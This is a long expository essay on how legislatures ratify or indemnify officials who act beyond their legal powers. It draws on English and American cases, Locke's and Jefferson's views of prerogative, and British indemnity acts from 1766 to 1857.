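# Ratification and indemnity after the fact for officials who exceed their legal authority

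## What does it mean to approve an illegal official act afterwards?

Public officials in a constitutional state have only the powers that the law gives them. In a war or an epidemic, an official may decide that those powers are inadequate, act beyond them, and afterwards ask the legislature for approval. British ministers asked for this many times in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and Abraham Lincoln asked for it in July 1861, early in the American Civil War. Approval afterwards can take two forms. The legislature can approve the official's action itself, which lawyers call ratification, or it can pass an act of indemnity, a statute that frees people from legal liability for what they did. Most of the precedents are old, but the problem could still arise today. An official who believed that an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe might find no statute that let anyone shut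 it down.

### Acting without authority

An official exceeds legal authority by doing something in office that no statute or rule of common law permits. The power may not exist, may belong to somebody else, or may come with conditions that the official ignores, as when the police search the house next door to the one on the warrant. In common-law countries (England and the countries that took their law from it, among them the United States and Australia), an official who takes a person's goods without legal power commits the same wrong as a neighbour who takes them, and the owner can sue in the ordinary courts.

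The standard authority is an English case, *Entick v Carrington & Ors* (1765). In November 1762 the Earl of Halifax, a Secretary of State, signed a warrant against John Entick, whom an informer had named as a writer for a weekly paper hostile to the government. Four royal messengers searched Entick's house for four hours and took him away with some of his papers. Entick sued them for trespass. The messengers argued that they had a warrant and that Secretaries of State had issued similar ones since the Revolution of 1688. The judges could find nothing in the law books that gave Halifax such a power, so they held the warrant void and gave judgment for Entick. The jury had set his damages at £300. The judges also addressed the argument that the state does better to seize a libel before publication, replying that "if the Legislature be of that opinion they will make it lawful."

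The messengers lost even though a minister, Halifax, had sent them. An order gives a subordinate only the power that its giver has, and Halifax had none. The messengers also claimed protection under a statute of 1750 that covered constables who obeyed a magistrate's warrant, but the judges held that it covered neither them nor Halifax. Only Parliament could protect subordinates, and it had not protected royal messengers.

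In *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), the jurist A. V. Dicey turned this into a general principle. Every official, from prime minister to tax collector, is as responsible as any other citizen for acts done without legal justification. Officials are therefore personally liable, meaning that they can themselves be sued for damages or prosecuted for illegal acts done in office. Dicey thought this set England apart from France, where special tribunals judged officials under a separate body of law. The House of Lords took the same position in *M v Home Office* (1993), saying that judges enforce the law against ministers who act in the monarch's name, though they cannot enforce it against the monarch.

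An American case shows how hard the rule can bite. During the war with Mexico a New York merchant named Harmony followed the United States army south, trading from his wagons with official permission. In February 1847 he decided to go no further. Colonel Doniphan ordered Lieutenant-Colonel Mitchell to make him come along on the march to Chihuahua, some 300 miles off, and Mitchell did so. The army used Harmony's wagons and mules in battle and lost most of the mules. When the troops left the city his goods stayed behind, and the Mexican authorities confiscated them. Harmony sued Mitchell, and a jury awarded him $90,806.44. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award in *Mitchell v. Harmony*, a case from its December term of 1851. Of the colonel's order, Chief Justice Taney wrote that it "may palliate, but it cannot justify." (It did not help Mitchell that he had advised the order and volunteered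 to carry it out.)

Taney allowed one exception, under which an officer may take private property without committing trespass if the danger is immediate or the public need is so urgent that the civil authorities would act too late. A jury judges this by the facts as they reasonably appeared to the officer at the time, so an honest mistake based on good information does not defeat the defence. The government must then pay the owner in full. Mitchell could not use the exception because the army had wanted the wagons for a distant expedition and was under no threat when it took them. English law is less open to this defence. Endicott, in *Notes on key cases*, reads *Entick* as authority that state necessity cannot make an otherwise unlawful act lawful.

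The rule still applies, and in Australia it applies almost in full. In the High Court of Australia's *Abdel-Hady v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026), an immigration officer had kept an Austrian man in detention although he was too ill to fly home. The officer was following a reading of the Migration Act that the High Court had upheld in 2004. The court overruled that decision in November 2023, which meant that the detention had lacked authority from 28 July 2022, when removal ceased to be a real prospect. The government asked for a new defence for officers who had followed the court's earlier ruling, but the court refused. Chief Justice Gageler and two colleagues accepted that the law can put officers in real difficulty, and wrote that legislation could ease this difficulty but judges should not. The federal government had already conceded that, as the officer's employer, it would be liable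 for his wrong, so his personal liability mattered mainly because it allowed the detained man to claim compensation from the government.

Other countries have softened Dicey's principle considerably. As the High Court of Australia noted, American courts now give officials "qualified immunity", which blocks claims for damages unless the official violated clearly established rights that a reasonable person would have known about. Canadian courts protect officials who reasonably relied on a law that a court later struck down. Australian law shields officers who carry out a court's order, even an invalid one. Soldiers have had some protection for much longer. In *Despan v. Olney* (1852), a federal court in Rhode Island held that under martial law (rule by military force in place of the ordinary courts and police) an order that appeared to be within a superior's authority protected the man who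 obeyed it, and the superior was answerable for any secret abuse of his power. How much an official risks therefore depends on the country, the period and whether the official is a soldier.

### One seizure, five legal outcomes

Suppose an epidemic is spreading and the hospitals have nearly run out of the drug that treats it. A wholesaler has a warehouse full of it, worth £2 million, and will not sell at the price the government offers. No law lets the health minister take private stock. Parliament is sitting and could pass one within the week, and the hospitals can last that long, so even Taney's exception for urgent necessity would not help her. She signs an order to take the drug anyway. An officer breaks the warehouse lock, and lorries take the drug to the hospitals.

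If nothing else happens, the wholesaler can sue the officer for breaking in and the minister for ordering it. Either may have to pay for the whole loss; the trial judge in *Mitchell v. Harmony* described the colonel and his subordinate as "jointly and severally responsible". A prosecutor might also charge them over the broken lock. The seizure would still be illegal even though the drug saved patients.

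Five different things could change this, and people often run them together.

| | What it is and who grants it | Is the seizure lawful? | Can the owner recover compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization in advance | Legal power that the legislature grants before the official acts | Yes, from the start | Whatever the statute or the constitution provides |
| Ratification | The legislature's approval, after the fact, of an act the official had no authority to do | Usually, as if the power had existed all along | Whatever the ratifying statute or the constitution provides |
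| Act of indemnity | A statute that frees people from legal liability for past illegal acts | Only if the statute declares it so | Usually not, unless the statute provides for payment |
| Pardon | Forgiveness of a crime by the head of state, normally for a named person | No | Yes, by suing |
| Amnesty | Release of a whole class of people from criminal liability, by the legislature or in some countries the executive | No | Yes, unless the amnesty also bars civil claims |

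Authorization in advance leaves little to dispute. If Parliament had passed a law on medical emergencies the year before, the minister and the officer would have been doing their jobs, as long as they kept to its terms. The wholesaler could claim payment but could not sue for trespass. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment would guarantee him just compensation.

Ratification aims at the same result by supplying the missing authority retroactively. In *Mattingly v. District of Columbia* the U.S. Supreme Court called it "equivalent to an original authority", borrowing a maxim from the law of agency, which treats an employer who approves an agent's unauthorized deal as having ordered it. The court repeated in *Swayne & Hoyt v. United States* (1937) that Congress can "give the force of law to official action unauthorized when taken." After ratification, the law treats the minister as having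 had the power and the officer as having entered lawfully, so the wholesaler's suit fails, possibly after it has begun. The court held in *United States v. Heinszen & Company* (1907) that the start of a lawsuit does not take away Congress's right to ratify. It gave effect to Congress's ratification, in June 1906, of customs duties that American authorities had collected in the Philippines before March 1902.

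*Mattingly* also states that a legislature can ratify only what it could have authorized. If an American legislature could not have ordered the seizure of the drug without payment, it could not make an unpaid seizure lawful by approving it later. A sovereign parliament like Britain's is not limited in this way.

An act of indemnity is harder to define than ratification because it can do either of two things. On Dicey's definition, the statute may make the illegal transaction legal, which has much the same effect as ratification, or it may simply free individuals from liability for having broken the law. Under the second kind, the seizure of the medicine stays illegal, but the minister and the officer are not liable for it if they meet the statute's terms. These often include a good-faith clause, which limits protection to acts honestly done for the stated public purpose, so an officer who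 had kept a few crates to sell would still be liable. The wholesaler fares worst, because he has suffered an acknowledged wrong and lost his remedy for it, unless the legislature votes him some money. He also cannot expect a court to consider whether the indemnity was wise. Keith, in *Responsible government in the Dominions*, quotes the Privy Council, then the highest court for the British colonies, refusing in 1907 to do anything about a Natal statute "beyond deciding whether the Act applies."

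Lawyers also use "indemnity" to mean the government's payment of damages that a court has awarded against an official. Taney had this sort of relief partly in mind when he said that any "protection or indemnity" for Mitchell was a matter for the political branches. The difference is large for the wholesaler, who wins his case and gets his £2 million if the treasury reimburses the officer. The public then pays for medicine that was taken for its benefit.

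A pardon does much less than either form of approval because it covers only criminal liability. The officer would escape punishment for the lock, but the minister would need her own pardon, and the wholesaler could still sue them both. A pardon also bypasses the legislature, and where the head of state acts on ministers' advice, the minister's own colleagues would in effect be forgiving her.

Amnesty usually follows a civil war or other general upheaval, and it tends to cover people on both sides. After the epidemic, it might cover both the officials who seized drugs and the citizens who broke quarantine, though the seizure would still be unlawful. A statute's title is a poor guide to its legal effect. In 1660, after two decades of civil war and republican government, the English Parliament passed "An Act of Free and Generall Pardon, Indemnity, and Oblivion". One has to read the clauses of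 such a statute to learn who went free and who could still sue.

### Discipline or invitation

A minister who breaks the law and hopes for approval carries the risk herself until the legislature votes. She has to explain in public what she did and why, to people who may dislike or disbelieve her. On one view, this is a good discipline because an official who must ask for approval, and may not get it, will break the law only when the need is plain enough for others to see. Oren Gross's extra-legal measures model, a modern theory, depends heavily on that claim. Under the model, officials may break the law in extreme cases if they admit it and accept the public's verdict.

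The opposing claim is that officials come to expect approval. If legislatures nearly always approve, officials face little real risk, and a minister who knows this will seize the warehouse even when she could have waited a week for a statute, leaving the owner to bear the loss. A version of this worry also applies to John Locke's seventeenth-century defence of a ruler's power to act against the law for the public good.

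Suspending habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner can make the jailer justify the detention before a judge, kept prisoners in custody but did not make an unlawful arrest lawful. Officials therefore counted on an act of indemnity being passed before the suspension expired. Dicey wrote that this prospect "does in truth arm the executive with arbitrary powers", but he cautioned against making too much of it because the relief was "prospective and uncertain". He reasoned that public suspicion of gross abuse might make an indemnity hard to obtain, and that its terms might turn out to be narrow.

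His own account of the record weakens the second half of this argument. He reported that whenever a suspension had lasted for any length of time, an indemnity had "constantly" followed. Any restraint would therefore have to come mostly from the indemnity's terms, since an official who expected some sort of indemnity could still fear a narrow one. That fear could be greater for the officer who broke the lock than for the minister, whose government probably commands a majority and who may help to draft the bill. The officer has no such influence and has to guess in advance whether the wording will cover him.

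## May an official break the law for the public good? Locke and Jefferson

The courts would hold the health minister liable for the seized drug no matter how good her reasons were. The English philosopher John Locke thought that a ruler who broke the law for good enough reasons had used his power rightly. He argued this in the *Second Treatise of Government* (around 1690), and Thomas Jefferson took up much of his argument more than a century later as president of the United States. Jefferson added that the official must admit what he has done and accept a verdict on it.

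### Locke's argument

In Teaching American History's *Second Treatise Chapters 13-15*, Locke calls the legislature supreme for as long as the government lasts and gives it the right to punish officials who misapply its laws. But he doubts that it can deal with everything. It sits only part of the time, while somebody must always be on hand to execute the laws, and it is "usually too numerous, and so too slow" for urgent business. Its members also cannot foresee every accident, so a law that works well in ordinary times may do harm when officials apply it rigidly. In Locke's example, the law protects an innocent man's house, but if the house next door is burning, pulling his down may be the only way to stop the fire.

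Locke lets the executive use its own judgment to serve the community, "without the prescription of the law and sometimes even against it", and he calls this power prerogative. Much of it is modest, such as deciding when and where Parliament will meet, pardoning people whose offences deserve it, and handling matters on which the law is silent "till the legislative can conveniently be assembled to provide for it." Acting against a law is bolder, and Locke justifies it by a law of nature that he ranks above any statute, which is to preserve as many members of society as possible. Oddly, he sets a time limit only where the law is silent, and does not say that a ruler who has broken a statute must go to the legislature as soon as it can meet.

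Locke distinguishes the proper use of prerogative from its abuse by the effect on the people. If a dispute arises, he writes, the tendency of the act to their good or hurt "will easily decide that question." He expects few disputes, because people rarely quarrel with a power that a ruler uses for their benefit. On this account, prerogative is the people's permission for their rulers to act without the law or against it, and their acquiescence afterwards. But it is hard to accept that the question is easily decided when an act helps some of the people and hurts others, as the drug seizure saved patients at the wholesaler's expense. Locke also does not say who should pay for the house that the ruler pulls down.

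Locke saw a danger in good rulers. The wisest English kings, he says, had the widest prerogative, because their subjects saw that they meant well and overlooked their lapses. A worse king would then claim the same latitude as a right of his office. Locke repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes are the "most dangerous to the liberties of their people", and adds that it sometimes took public disorder to recover what the people had let go. His remedy is for the people to limit the prerogative by statute once a ruler has misused it. He argues that this takes nothing from the ruler, who never had a right to do harm. But the remedy comes only after the misuse, and silent acquiescence leaves no record of why people put up with the first breach, so a bad king can describe the precedent as he likes.

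Locke says "there can be no judge on earth" of whether a ruler has used prerogative properly when the legislature depends on that ruler to summon it. The people can only "appeal to Heaven", which means that they must decide for themselves whether their cause justifies resistance and leave the final judgment to God. In practice this means revolution. Locke expected it to be rare, since it does not begin until the majority feel the grievance and grow weary of it. A single person has the same right of appeal in theory but would have little chance of success.

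Locke's bleak answer, however, applies to a legislature that cannot meet unless the executive calls it. Elsewhere he says that an executive with no share in lawmaking is accountable to the legislature, which may replace him at will. By his own reasoning, then, a legislature that meets on a fixed timetable and can remove the executive could serve as the judge he thought was missing, though he does not draw this conclusion in his chapter on prerogative.

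### Inside the constitution or outside it

Locke never says plainly whether prerogative is part of the constitution or lies outside it. If it is part of the constitution, a minister who uses it properly acts lawfully and needs nobody's approval. If it lies outside, her act is illegal, however wise, until somebody with authority approves it.

The text gives some support to both readings. Locke puts breaking a statute under the same heading as calling a parliament, which was an ordinary legal power of the English crown, and he says that the people can define prerogative by law. Both points suggest a power within the constitution. But when he explains why a law must sometimes give way, he appeals to nature, not to any rule of English government. According to Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, the political scientist Carl Friedrich argued that Locke's prerogative was an exceptional but legal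 power inherent in the constitutional order. Gross places the power outside the law and treats Locke as a forerunner of the extra-legal measures model.

Americans have argued more narrowly about whether the Constitution of 1787 gave the president the power Locke described. Edward Corwin said in *The President: Office and Powers* (1940) that the framers had in mind "a broad range of autonomous executive power", and this became the usual view among political scientists, historians and lawyers. Adler (2012), in *The framers and executive prerogative*, finds no evidence for it. James Wilson, whom Corwin described as the leader of the delegates who wanted a strong executive, told the Constitutional Convention that executive power meant executing the laws and appointing officers. Nobody there proposed a broader power, and James Madison wanted executive powers "confined and defined".

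Adler also relies on the clause that orders the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", which is hard to reconcile with a power to break them. By 1766, the judge Lord Mansfield had explained that even the British king could no longer suspend laws. On Corwin's reading, the framers would therefore have given the president a power that the English had already discarded. Adler concludes that a president who breaks the law in an emergency acts unconstitutionally, and can only explain himself to Congress and ask it to ratify the act.

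Adler makes a strong case about what the delegates said. He is less convincing when he presents ratification after the fact as the framers' solution to emergencies. The Constitution mentions neither this practice nor prerogative. His evidence for it comes from English practice, revolutionary Virginia and what politicians said and did after 1789, and he quotes no delegate who proposed it at the Convention. It looks more like a custom that early American politicians already had and kept using, and Jefferson wrote about it more fully than most.

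### Jefferson and the Louisiana Purchase

In 1803 American negotiators agreed to buy Louisiana, a territory west of the Mississippi, from France. Jefferson wanted it but believed that the federal government had no power to acquire it. He wrote to John C. Breckinridge on 12 August that the Constitution did not provide for holding foreign territory, "still less for incorporating foreign nations into our Union." The executive, he wrote, had "done an act beyond the Constitution" by taking the opportunity.

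Jefferson proposed to correct this in two steps. Congress should approve the treaty and pay for the land, and then the government should ask the nation for a constitutional amendment confirming what it had done without authority. The amendment mattered because Congress had no more power than the president to acquire the territory and so, on the principle of *Mattingly*, could not ratify the purchase alone. By approving it, Congress would exceed its own powers too, and both Congress and the president would need the nation's approval.

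Jefferson compared the government to a guardian who spends a child's money on valuable neighboring land. When the child comes of age, the guardian explains that he did it for the child's good and adds, "I pretend to no right to bind you: you may disavow me". If the child does so, the guardian must get out of the scrape as best he can. Jefferson was confident that the nation would not disavow the Louisiana Purchase, and he thought that its approval, which he called an "act of indemnity", would strengthen the Constitution "by more strongly marking out its lines." When an official admits that he broke the law instead of claiming that it allowed his act, he leaves the legal limit in place for his successors, so Locke's bad king could not easily turn the breach into a right of his office.

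Gross distinguishes Locke from Jefferson by the timing and form of public approval. For Locke, the public consents in advance, in general and by implication, while for Jefferson it must explicitly approve a particular act after it has happened. This slightly overstates the difference in timing, since Locke also speaks of the people acquiescing in an act "when so done". The firmer difference is that Locke allows the people to approve by silence, while Jefferson requires that they be told what they are approving.

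The guardian analogy makes the arrangement look fairer to the ward than it was. By the time the nation voted on an amendment, the treaty would bind the country and the sellers would have their money, so the voters could hardly have given Louisiana back. The analogy also leaves out the people who already lived there. In the same letter, Jefferson plans to move the Indians east of the Mississippi into the new territory in exchange for their land, and he does not suggest asking for their approval.

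Jefferson drafted an amendment, and the New York Public Library's record of his *Draft of a proposed amendment to the United States Constitution* notes that Madison pencilled comments on it. But Jefferson soon became reluctant to admit publicly that he had exceeded his authority. On 18 August, six days after the letter to Breckinridge, he told Madison that "the less we say about constitutional difficulties respecting Louisiana the better." Princeton Alumni Weekly explains that his advisers had warned him that the French were having second thoughts and that delay might end the deal.

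Jefferson argued on both sides in a letter to Wilson Carey Nicholas of 7 September 1803. Nicholas had pointed out that the Constitution lets Congress admit new states without saying where they must be. Jefferson replied that on this reading Congress could admit England, Ireland or Holland. He preferred to ask the nation for more power and urged, "Let us not make it a blank paper by construction", meaning by loose interpretation. But he also wanted Congress to act "with as little debate as possible", especially on the constitutional point, and promised to go along "with satisfaction" if his friends disagreed about the amendment. The Senate approved the treaty on 20 October, and no amendment followed.

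Jefferson fell short of his own standard. The treaty was public, and both Houses had a say on it, but he did not tell the country that he believed it was unconstitutional. Gross raises the same doubt, noting that Jefferson admitted the illegality in a private letter. Fear of losing the deal explains why he kept quiet while the French could still withdraw, but not why he never sought the nation's verdict once the land was safely American.

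In Jefferson's defence, it was open to dispute whether the Louisiana Purchase was illegal. Thomas Paine wrote to him on 23 September 1803 that it was one of those cases "with which the Constitution has nothing to do". If Paine or Nicholas was right, Jefferson had no breach to confess. But he did not think they were right, and a duty to confess is of little use if an official can escape it by finding a respectable argument that he himself rejects.

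### Burr's conspirators and the Chesapeake

Jefferson faced a harder case in his second term. In 1806 Aaron Burr, his former vice president, was gathering followers in the West for a scheme that historians still cannot fully explain. Burr may have planned an insurrection in Louisiana or a new republic in what is now Texas. General James Wilkinson, who commanded in New Orleans, had suspects arrested and sent to Washington, although the law entitled them to a trial in the territory.

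Jefferson defended the general in a letter of 3 February 1807 to Governor William C. C. Claiborne. He wrote that on great occasions a good officer must be ready to go "beyond the strict line of law" when public safety requires it, and that the officer's motives will justify him. Gross and Adler both end their quotation there, but Jefferson's sentence goes on to limit the justification to cases where the officer has some discretion and shows "no indulgence of private feelings."

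Jefferson also predicted that the public would support the arrests as long as they went no further than Burr and men like him, several of whom he named. He was probably right, which is worrying because the public's verdict may depend more on what people think of the prisoners than on whether the army needed to ship them across the country. Locke's reliance on public acquiescence has the same weakness, and asking the public for an explicit answer does not remove it.

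Jefferson came closest to following his own doctrine later that year. In June 1807 a British warship attacked the American frigate *Chesapeake* off Virginia, and war seemed likely. While Congress was in recess, Jefferson bought military stores with money it had not voted for that purpose, and he told it so when it met in late October. A newspaper also printed his message, so the public could read it (Georgia Historic Newspapers). He explained that waiting for a law "would have lost occasions which might not be retrieved." He trusted Congress to approve what it would have wanted done had it been in session.

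In the House, Samuel Dana of Connecticut, who belonged to the opposing Federalist party, put the issue to members as a hypothetical. Had they been assembled at the time and known all the circumstances, would they have authorized the spending? If Congress condemned it, he said in a passage that Adler quotes, "the officers must bear the loss". Congress approved. (Adler says that the money went on gunboats, but Jefferson's message speaks of military stores, and Congress passed a separate law for new gunboats that December.)

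Congress seems to have given its approval through an ordinary appropriation. The U.S. Congress's *Acts of the Tenth Congress of the United States* includes a law of 24 November 1807 that added money to the navy's budget for the year, including $310,554.60 for "ordnance and military stores". The law does not mention any earlier purchase or breach of the law, and it contains no words of indemnity. Congress provided the money and left Jefferson to admit the breach in his message. The debate set out the constitutional limit, but a later reader of the statute alone would not know that a president had crossed it.

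### The letter to Colvin

Jefferson gave his fullest account in retirement, when John B. Colvin, who was helping Wilkinson with his memoirs, asked him whether high officers sometimes had a duty to go beyond the law. Jefferson replied in a letter of 20 September 1810 that obeying the written law is a high duty but saving the country is a higher one. He wrote that losing the country by strictly obeying the law would be "absurdly sacrificing the end to the means." He took his easy examples from the Revolutionary War. George Washington turned his cannon on a private house at Germantown and levelled the suburbs of Yorktown, and the governor of Virginia seized horses, carriages and provisions, and even conscripted men by force, to keep the army together.

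Jefferson then imagines a case with no threat to the nation's survival. Suppose the president could have bought the Floridas for a reasonable price in 1805, when Congress had not voted the money but would meet within three weeks. Jefferson thinks respect for the law and the short delay were strong reasons to wait. By the same reasoning, the health minister should have waited a week for her statute. But suppose the president foresaw that John Randolph, a congressman who often opposed Jefferson, would drag out the proceedings until the seller changed his mind. Jefferson thinks the president should then have made the purchase, and that "the act would have been approved."

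Jefferson's case goes well beyond Locke's burning house. Locke's ruler acts because the legislature is absent or slow, or because the law did not foresee the danger, whereas Jefferson's president acts to secure a bargain that an opponent in a sitting legislature might use its procedures to block. Almost any executive with a large project and a stubborn opposition could claim the same justification.

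Jefferson insists that Congress and the public must put themselves in Wilkinson's position. Wilkinson expected Burr to come from upriver and a British fleet to come from the sea. No fleet was coming, and Burr's force had collapsed before it reached the Mississippi, but Wilkinson did not know this and could act only on what he had heard. Jefferson's standard seems fair to an officer, and it resembles the rule on honest mistakes that Chief Justice Taney later applied in *Mitchell v. Harmony*.

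Some of Jefferson's other reasons are much worse. To justify sending the prisoners away, he cites apathetic judges, the lawyers who supported the accused and the "unknown disposition of the juries". Doubt about what a jury will decide is normal in a fair trial, with or without an emergency. If an official may remove prisoners because the local courts might free them, he is no longer subject to those courts at all.

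Jefferson limited the doctrine to people with great responsibilities, acting when the nation's safety "or some of its very high interests" are at stake. The last phrase is broad enough to cover the Florida case. He excluded minor officials, trifling consequences and cases where there is time to follow the law, because in those cases the example of breaking the law does more harm than the law's defects. The line between cases may be hard to see, but the good officer must "draw it at his own peril" and trust to his country's justice. American courts did make Captain George Little and General Andrew Jackson pay for illegal acts in office, though Congress eventually repaid both men.

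Jefferson ends the letter by asking Colvin to keep it out of the newspapers. Teaching American History's editor suspects that Jefferson expected it to be printed anyway, because he knew about the memoirs. Either way, he again put his frankest views on breaking the law in a letter he marked private.

### What Congress had to decide

Lucius Wilmerding Jr. drew a general rule from these episodes in "The President and the Law" (1952), which Gross quotes at length. Under this rule, high officers may sometimes have to act outside the law, but only for truly pressing reasons, and they must report those reasons to Congress immediately. Congress then investigates and is "the only judge of the propriety of the measure". If it finds that the officer acted honestly and under the urgent necessity he described, it has a duty to approve the act. If he acted needlessly, or out of malice or resentment, it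 may leave him to suffer the consequences.

Wilmerding's rule provides the judge on earth whom Locke could not find. That judge must be someone other than the president, Wilmerding argued, because a president who decides for himself what is necessary can find necessity wherever he likes, and so his power has no limit.

Wilmerding claimed that "every single one of our early statesmen" accepted this doctrine. Adler, who largely agrees with him, says only that nobody is on record asserting a right of the executive to break the law. The examples vary in strength. Virginia's legislature did indemnify Governor Nelson for the wartime seizures that Jefferson mentioned to Colvin, and Representative Alexander White cited this in the First Congress as the practice of "every limited government." In 1793, Alexander Hamilton was accused of breaking the laws on public spending as Treasury secretary, but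 he denied it and the House cleared him. Both sides in the debate agreed that a legislature should indemnify an officer in a sufficiently urgent case, but Congress had no admitted breach to approve. Gross, following Wilmerding, reports that in the similar debate over Wilkinson in 1807, members fought over what the general had done but agreed almost unanimously that an illegal suspension of habeas corpus could sometimes be justified.

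Jefferson and Dana agreed on the principle but applied different tests. Jefferson wanted Congress to judge by what the officer knew, while Dana asked what Congress itself would have authorized with "a knowledge of all the existing circumstances". For the munitions, both tests gave the same result, since everybody knew about the attack on the *Chesapeake*. For Wilkinson, the results could differ. Congress might have agreed to the removals if it knew only what Wilkinson had heard, but it would have had much less reason to authorize them if it knew there was no British fleet. Wilmerding's wording does not settle the matter, because he requires both honesty and real necessity without saying what happens to an officer who was honest but wrong.

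His rule also requires Congress to approve a deserving officer but only permits it to abandon an undeserving one, so an officer who can make a plausible case of necessity has good reason to expect approval. The Supreme Court encouraged that expectation in *The Appollon* (1824), which Adler describes. The court awarded damages against an official who had seized a ship in what he took to be an emergency, but Justice Joseph Story wrote that where an official had taken such responsibility in justifiable circumstances, "the Legislature will doubtless apply a proper indemnity."

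## How did British acts of indemnity work?

British practice was usually more open than the 1807 law that paid for Jefferson's munitions, which gave no sign that a president had overstepped his authority. Ministers who had acted illegally, or feared they had, introduced a bill and defended it in both Houses of Parliament. The resulting statute set out who could no longer be sued, and for what.

### From the illegal act to the statute

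The process began with an act that someone could challenge in court. In March 1923 police in Britain arrested about 110 people suspected of helping Irish rebels, and the government sent them to prison in Dublin without charge. One of them, Richard Purcell of Plumstead, was released on 17 May. He then issued a writ against the Home Secretary and claimed £500 in damages, according to Hansard's *House of Commons* (1923), part of the official record of debates.

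By 28 May the Commons was considering a bill that would end Purcell's case. He petitioned to speak against it, in person or through a lawyer, as did ten other deportees. The Speaker refused them all, saying that many bills affect particular people and the House would be "listening all day to claims of that kind." The Home Secretary, who was the defendant in the case, explained himself at length before he withdrew from the chamber. William Pringle, a Liberal member, complained that the House was to some extent taking over the work of a court.

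A government with a majority was unlikely to lose a vote on an indemnity bill, so much of the dispute was over the bill's terms. The terms determined which people, acts and dates it covered, whether those people had to have acted in good faith, and whether victims got anything in place of their lawsuits. Once the bill became law, an official could plead it as a defence, and a judge decided whether its wording covered his conduct.

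### Dicey's defence of the practice

Dicey called an act of indemnity "the legalisation of illegality" and considered it the "crowning proof of sovereign power". Ministers cannot release themselves from liability, and judges must apply the law as it stood when the official acted, so only Parliament can change the legal consequences retroactively. A minister who asks for an indemnity therefore acknowledges Parliament's superior authority.

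Dicey thought that acts of indemnity supported the rule of law, by which he meant the supremacy of ordinary law over arbitrary power. He wrote that in times of tumult or invasion ministers must sometimes break legal rules "for the sake of legality itself". In his view, they should summon Parliament at once if they need more power, do whatever is necessary in the meantime, and trust Parliament to indemnify them. He preferred this to a state of siege, in which the executive suspends the law at will, because an act of indemnity is itself a law, and judges interpret the wording that limits its protection. Dicey believed that English judges tended to read exceptions to the common law more narrowly than officials or members of Parliament would.

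He knew that critics might say this replaced the despotism of the Crown with the despotism of Parliament, and he answered that judges would interpret the act. But judges can do little if the act's wording is broad enough, and ministers usually write the first draft of it.

Indemnities can also become so regular that the law they excuse people for breaking no longer matters in practice. Dicey mentions that between 1727 and 1828 Parliament passed an act almost every year to free Protestant Dissenters from penalties for holding municipal office without taking the Church of England sacrament. A Dissenter who took office in the middle of that period could be fairly sure that another act would follow, so he had something close to permission even though the prohibition remained law.

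### The grain embargo of 1766

The harvest of 1766 was poor, and in September crowds rioted over the price of food. Parliament was not due to meet until November. Merchants could lawfully export wheat, but the Earl of Chatham's government stopped them by proclamation.

Everybody knew about the embargo, so the dispute was over whether ministers would admit that it was illegal. At first they refused. Chatham defended it as necessary and appealed to Locke, while his Lord Chancellor, Lord Camden, said it was at worst forty days of tyranny. Critics such as Lord Mansfield mostly accepted that the embargo had been sensible, but objected to the suggestion that necessity had made it lawful.

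The government's first bill protected the officers who had enforced the embargo but not the ministers who had advised it. The opposition insisted on adding the ministers, who would be admitting a breach of the law by accepting an indemnity. The final act barred lawsuits over the embargo, so exporters who had lost money could not recover it from the officials. Parliament stated in the preamble that the embargo order had no legal justification but that the public had needed it.

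Dicey treated this act as ending any claim by the Crown to make law by proclamation. The ministers escaped liability, but the statute recorded that they had exceeded their legal authority, so their successors could not cite the embargo as proof that the power existed. Jefferson later hoped for a similar result from an indemnity over Louisiana.

### Arrests without trial, 1801 and 1818

A future minister could learn much less from the next two acts. During the wars with revolutionary France, Parliament suspended habeas corpus for people the government held on suspicion of treason, and it renewed the suspension each year from 1794 to 1801. Dicey thought the "unavowed object" of such a suspension was to let officials do useful things that might not be strictly legal, with an indemnity to follow.

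The act of 1801 protected anyone who had arrested, imprisoned or detained people in Great Britain on suspicion of treason since 1 February 1793, a date before the first suspension. It covered those who gave or advised the orders as well as those who carried them out. Dicey thought its protection very limited, because an official could use it to excuse an irregular arrest but not extortion or acts of spite, and certainly not reckless cruelty to a prisoner. However, his examples were hypothetical, and he cited nobody who had sued successfully despite the act. If the government had held a prisoner for years under an irregular warrant, the act clearly applied, and he lost his claim without compensation.

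The act covered eight years of arrests, and no official had to list or explain his own. Parliament passed another indemnity act in 1818, after a shorter suspension that began in 1817, when the government feared a rising among radicals and distressed workers. This one also covered the suppression of unlawful assemblies. Secret committees of both Houses first examined the government's papers and reported in its favour.

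Ministers argued that an official could not defend an arrest in open court without exposing his informers. That may well have been true, but it would have been just as true if the informer had lied, and the government's use of spies was one of the things its critics most wanted to examine. In 1818, Sir Samuel Romilly and other opponents objected that the indemnity bill closed the courts to people who said officials had wrongly imprisoned them. Secret committees were a poor substitute because the prisoners could not answer the evidence.

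### The letters to the Bank of England

Three times in the nineteenth century, British governments promised an indemnity before anyone had broken the law. The Bank of England was then a private company whose notes circulated as money. To keep those notes convertible into gold, Sir Robert Peel's Bank Charter Act of 1844 let the Bank issue only £14 million of notes backed by securities, and any beyond that had to be backed by gold or silver. In a panic, merchants and other banks all wanted notes at once, and the Bank could run out of notes it was allowed to lend.

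This nearly happened in October 1847. On the 25th the prime minister, Lord John Russell, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Charles Wood, wrote to the Bank recommending that it lend more freely. They said they would propose a bill of indemnity when Parliament met if this led to "any infringement of the existing law". *The Suspension of the Bank Charter*, a New Zealand newspaper report of the time on Papers Past, includes the text. The ministers' conditions were that the Bank should charge at least 8 per cent interest, bring its notes back within the limit as soon as possible, and hand any extra profit to the public. The directors agreed the same day.

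The promise restored confidence and the Bank never had to exceed the limit, so Parliament passed no indemnity. But ministers had encouraged a company to break a statute, and they called Parliament early to account for it. Peel himself had said that in such a panic it was better to "authorise a violation of the law" than to risk the consequences, as Hansard records in the debate of 4 December 1857. In February 1848 the Commons resolved without a vote that ministers had been justified.

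Critics reasonably complained about the timing. According to a member in Hansard's *Bank Issues Indemnity Bill*, Wood had told a deputation of Liverpool merchants only five days before the letter that relaxing the act was entirely uncalled for. Anyone who had made plans based on that answer had relied on a law that ministers were about to set aside.

The government had to keep its promise ten years later. A financial crisis in the United States caused British trading houses and banks to fail, and between 10 October and 18 November 1857 the Bank's reserve of notes fell from about £4.5 million to about £1.4 million. Ministers sent a second letter, and this time the Bank exceeded the limit. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir George Cornewall Lewis, told the Commons that the government had "induced the Directors of the Bank of England to infringe" the statute.

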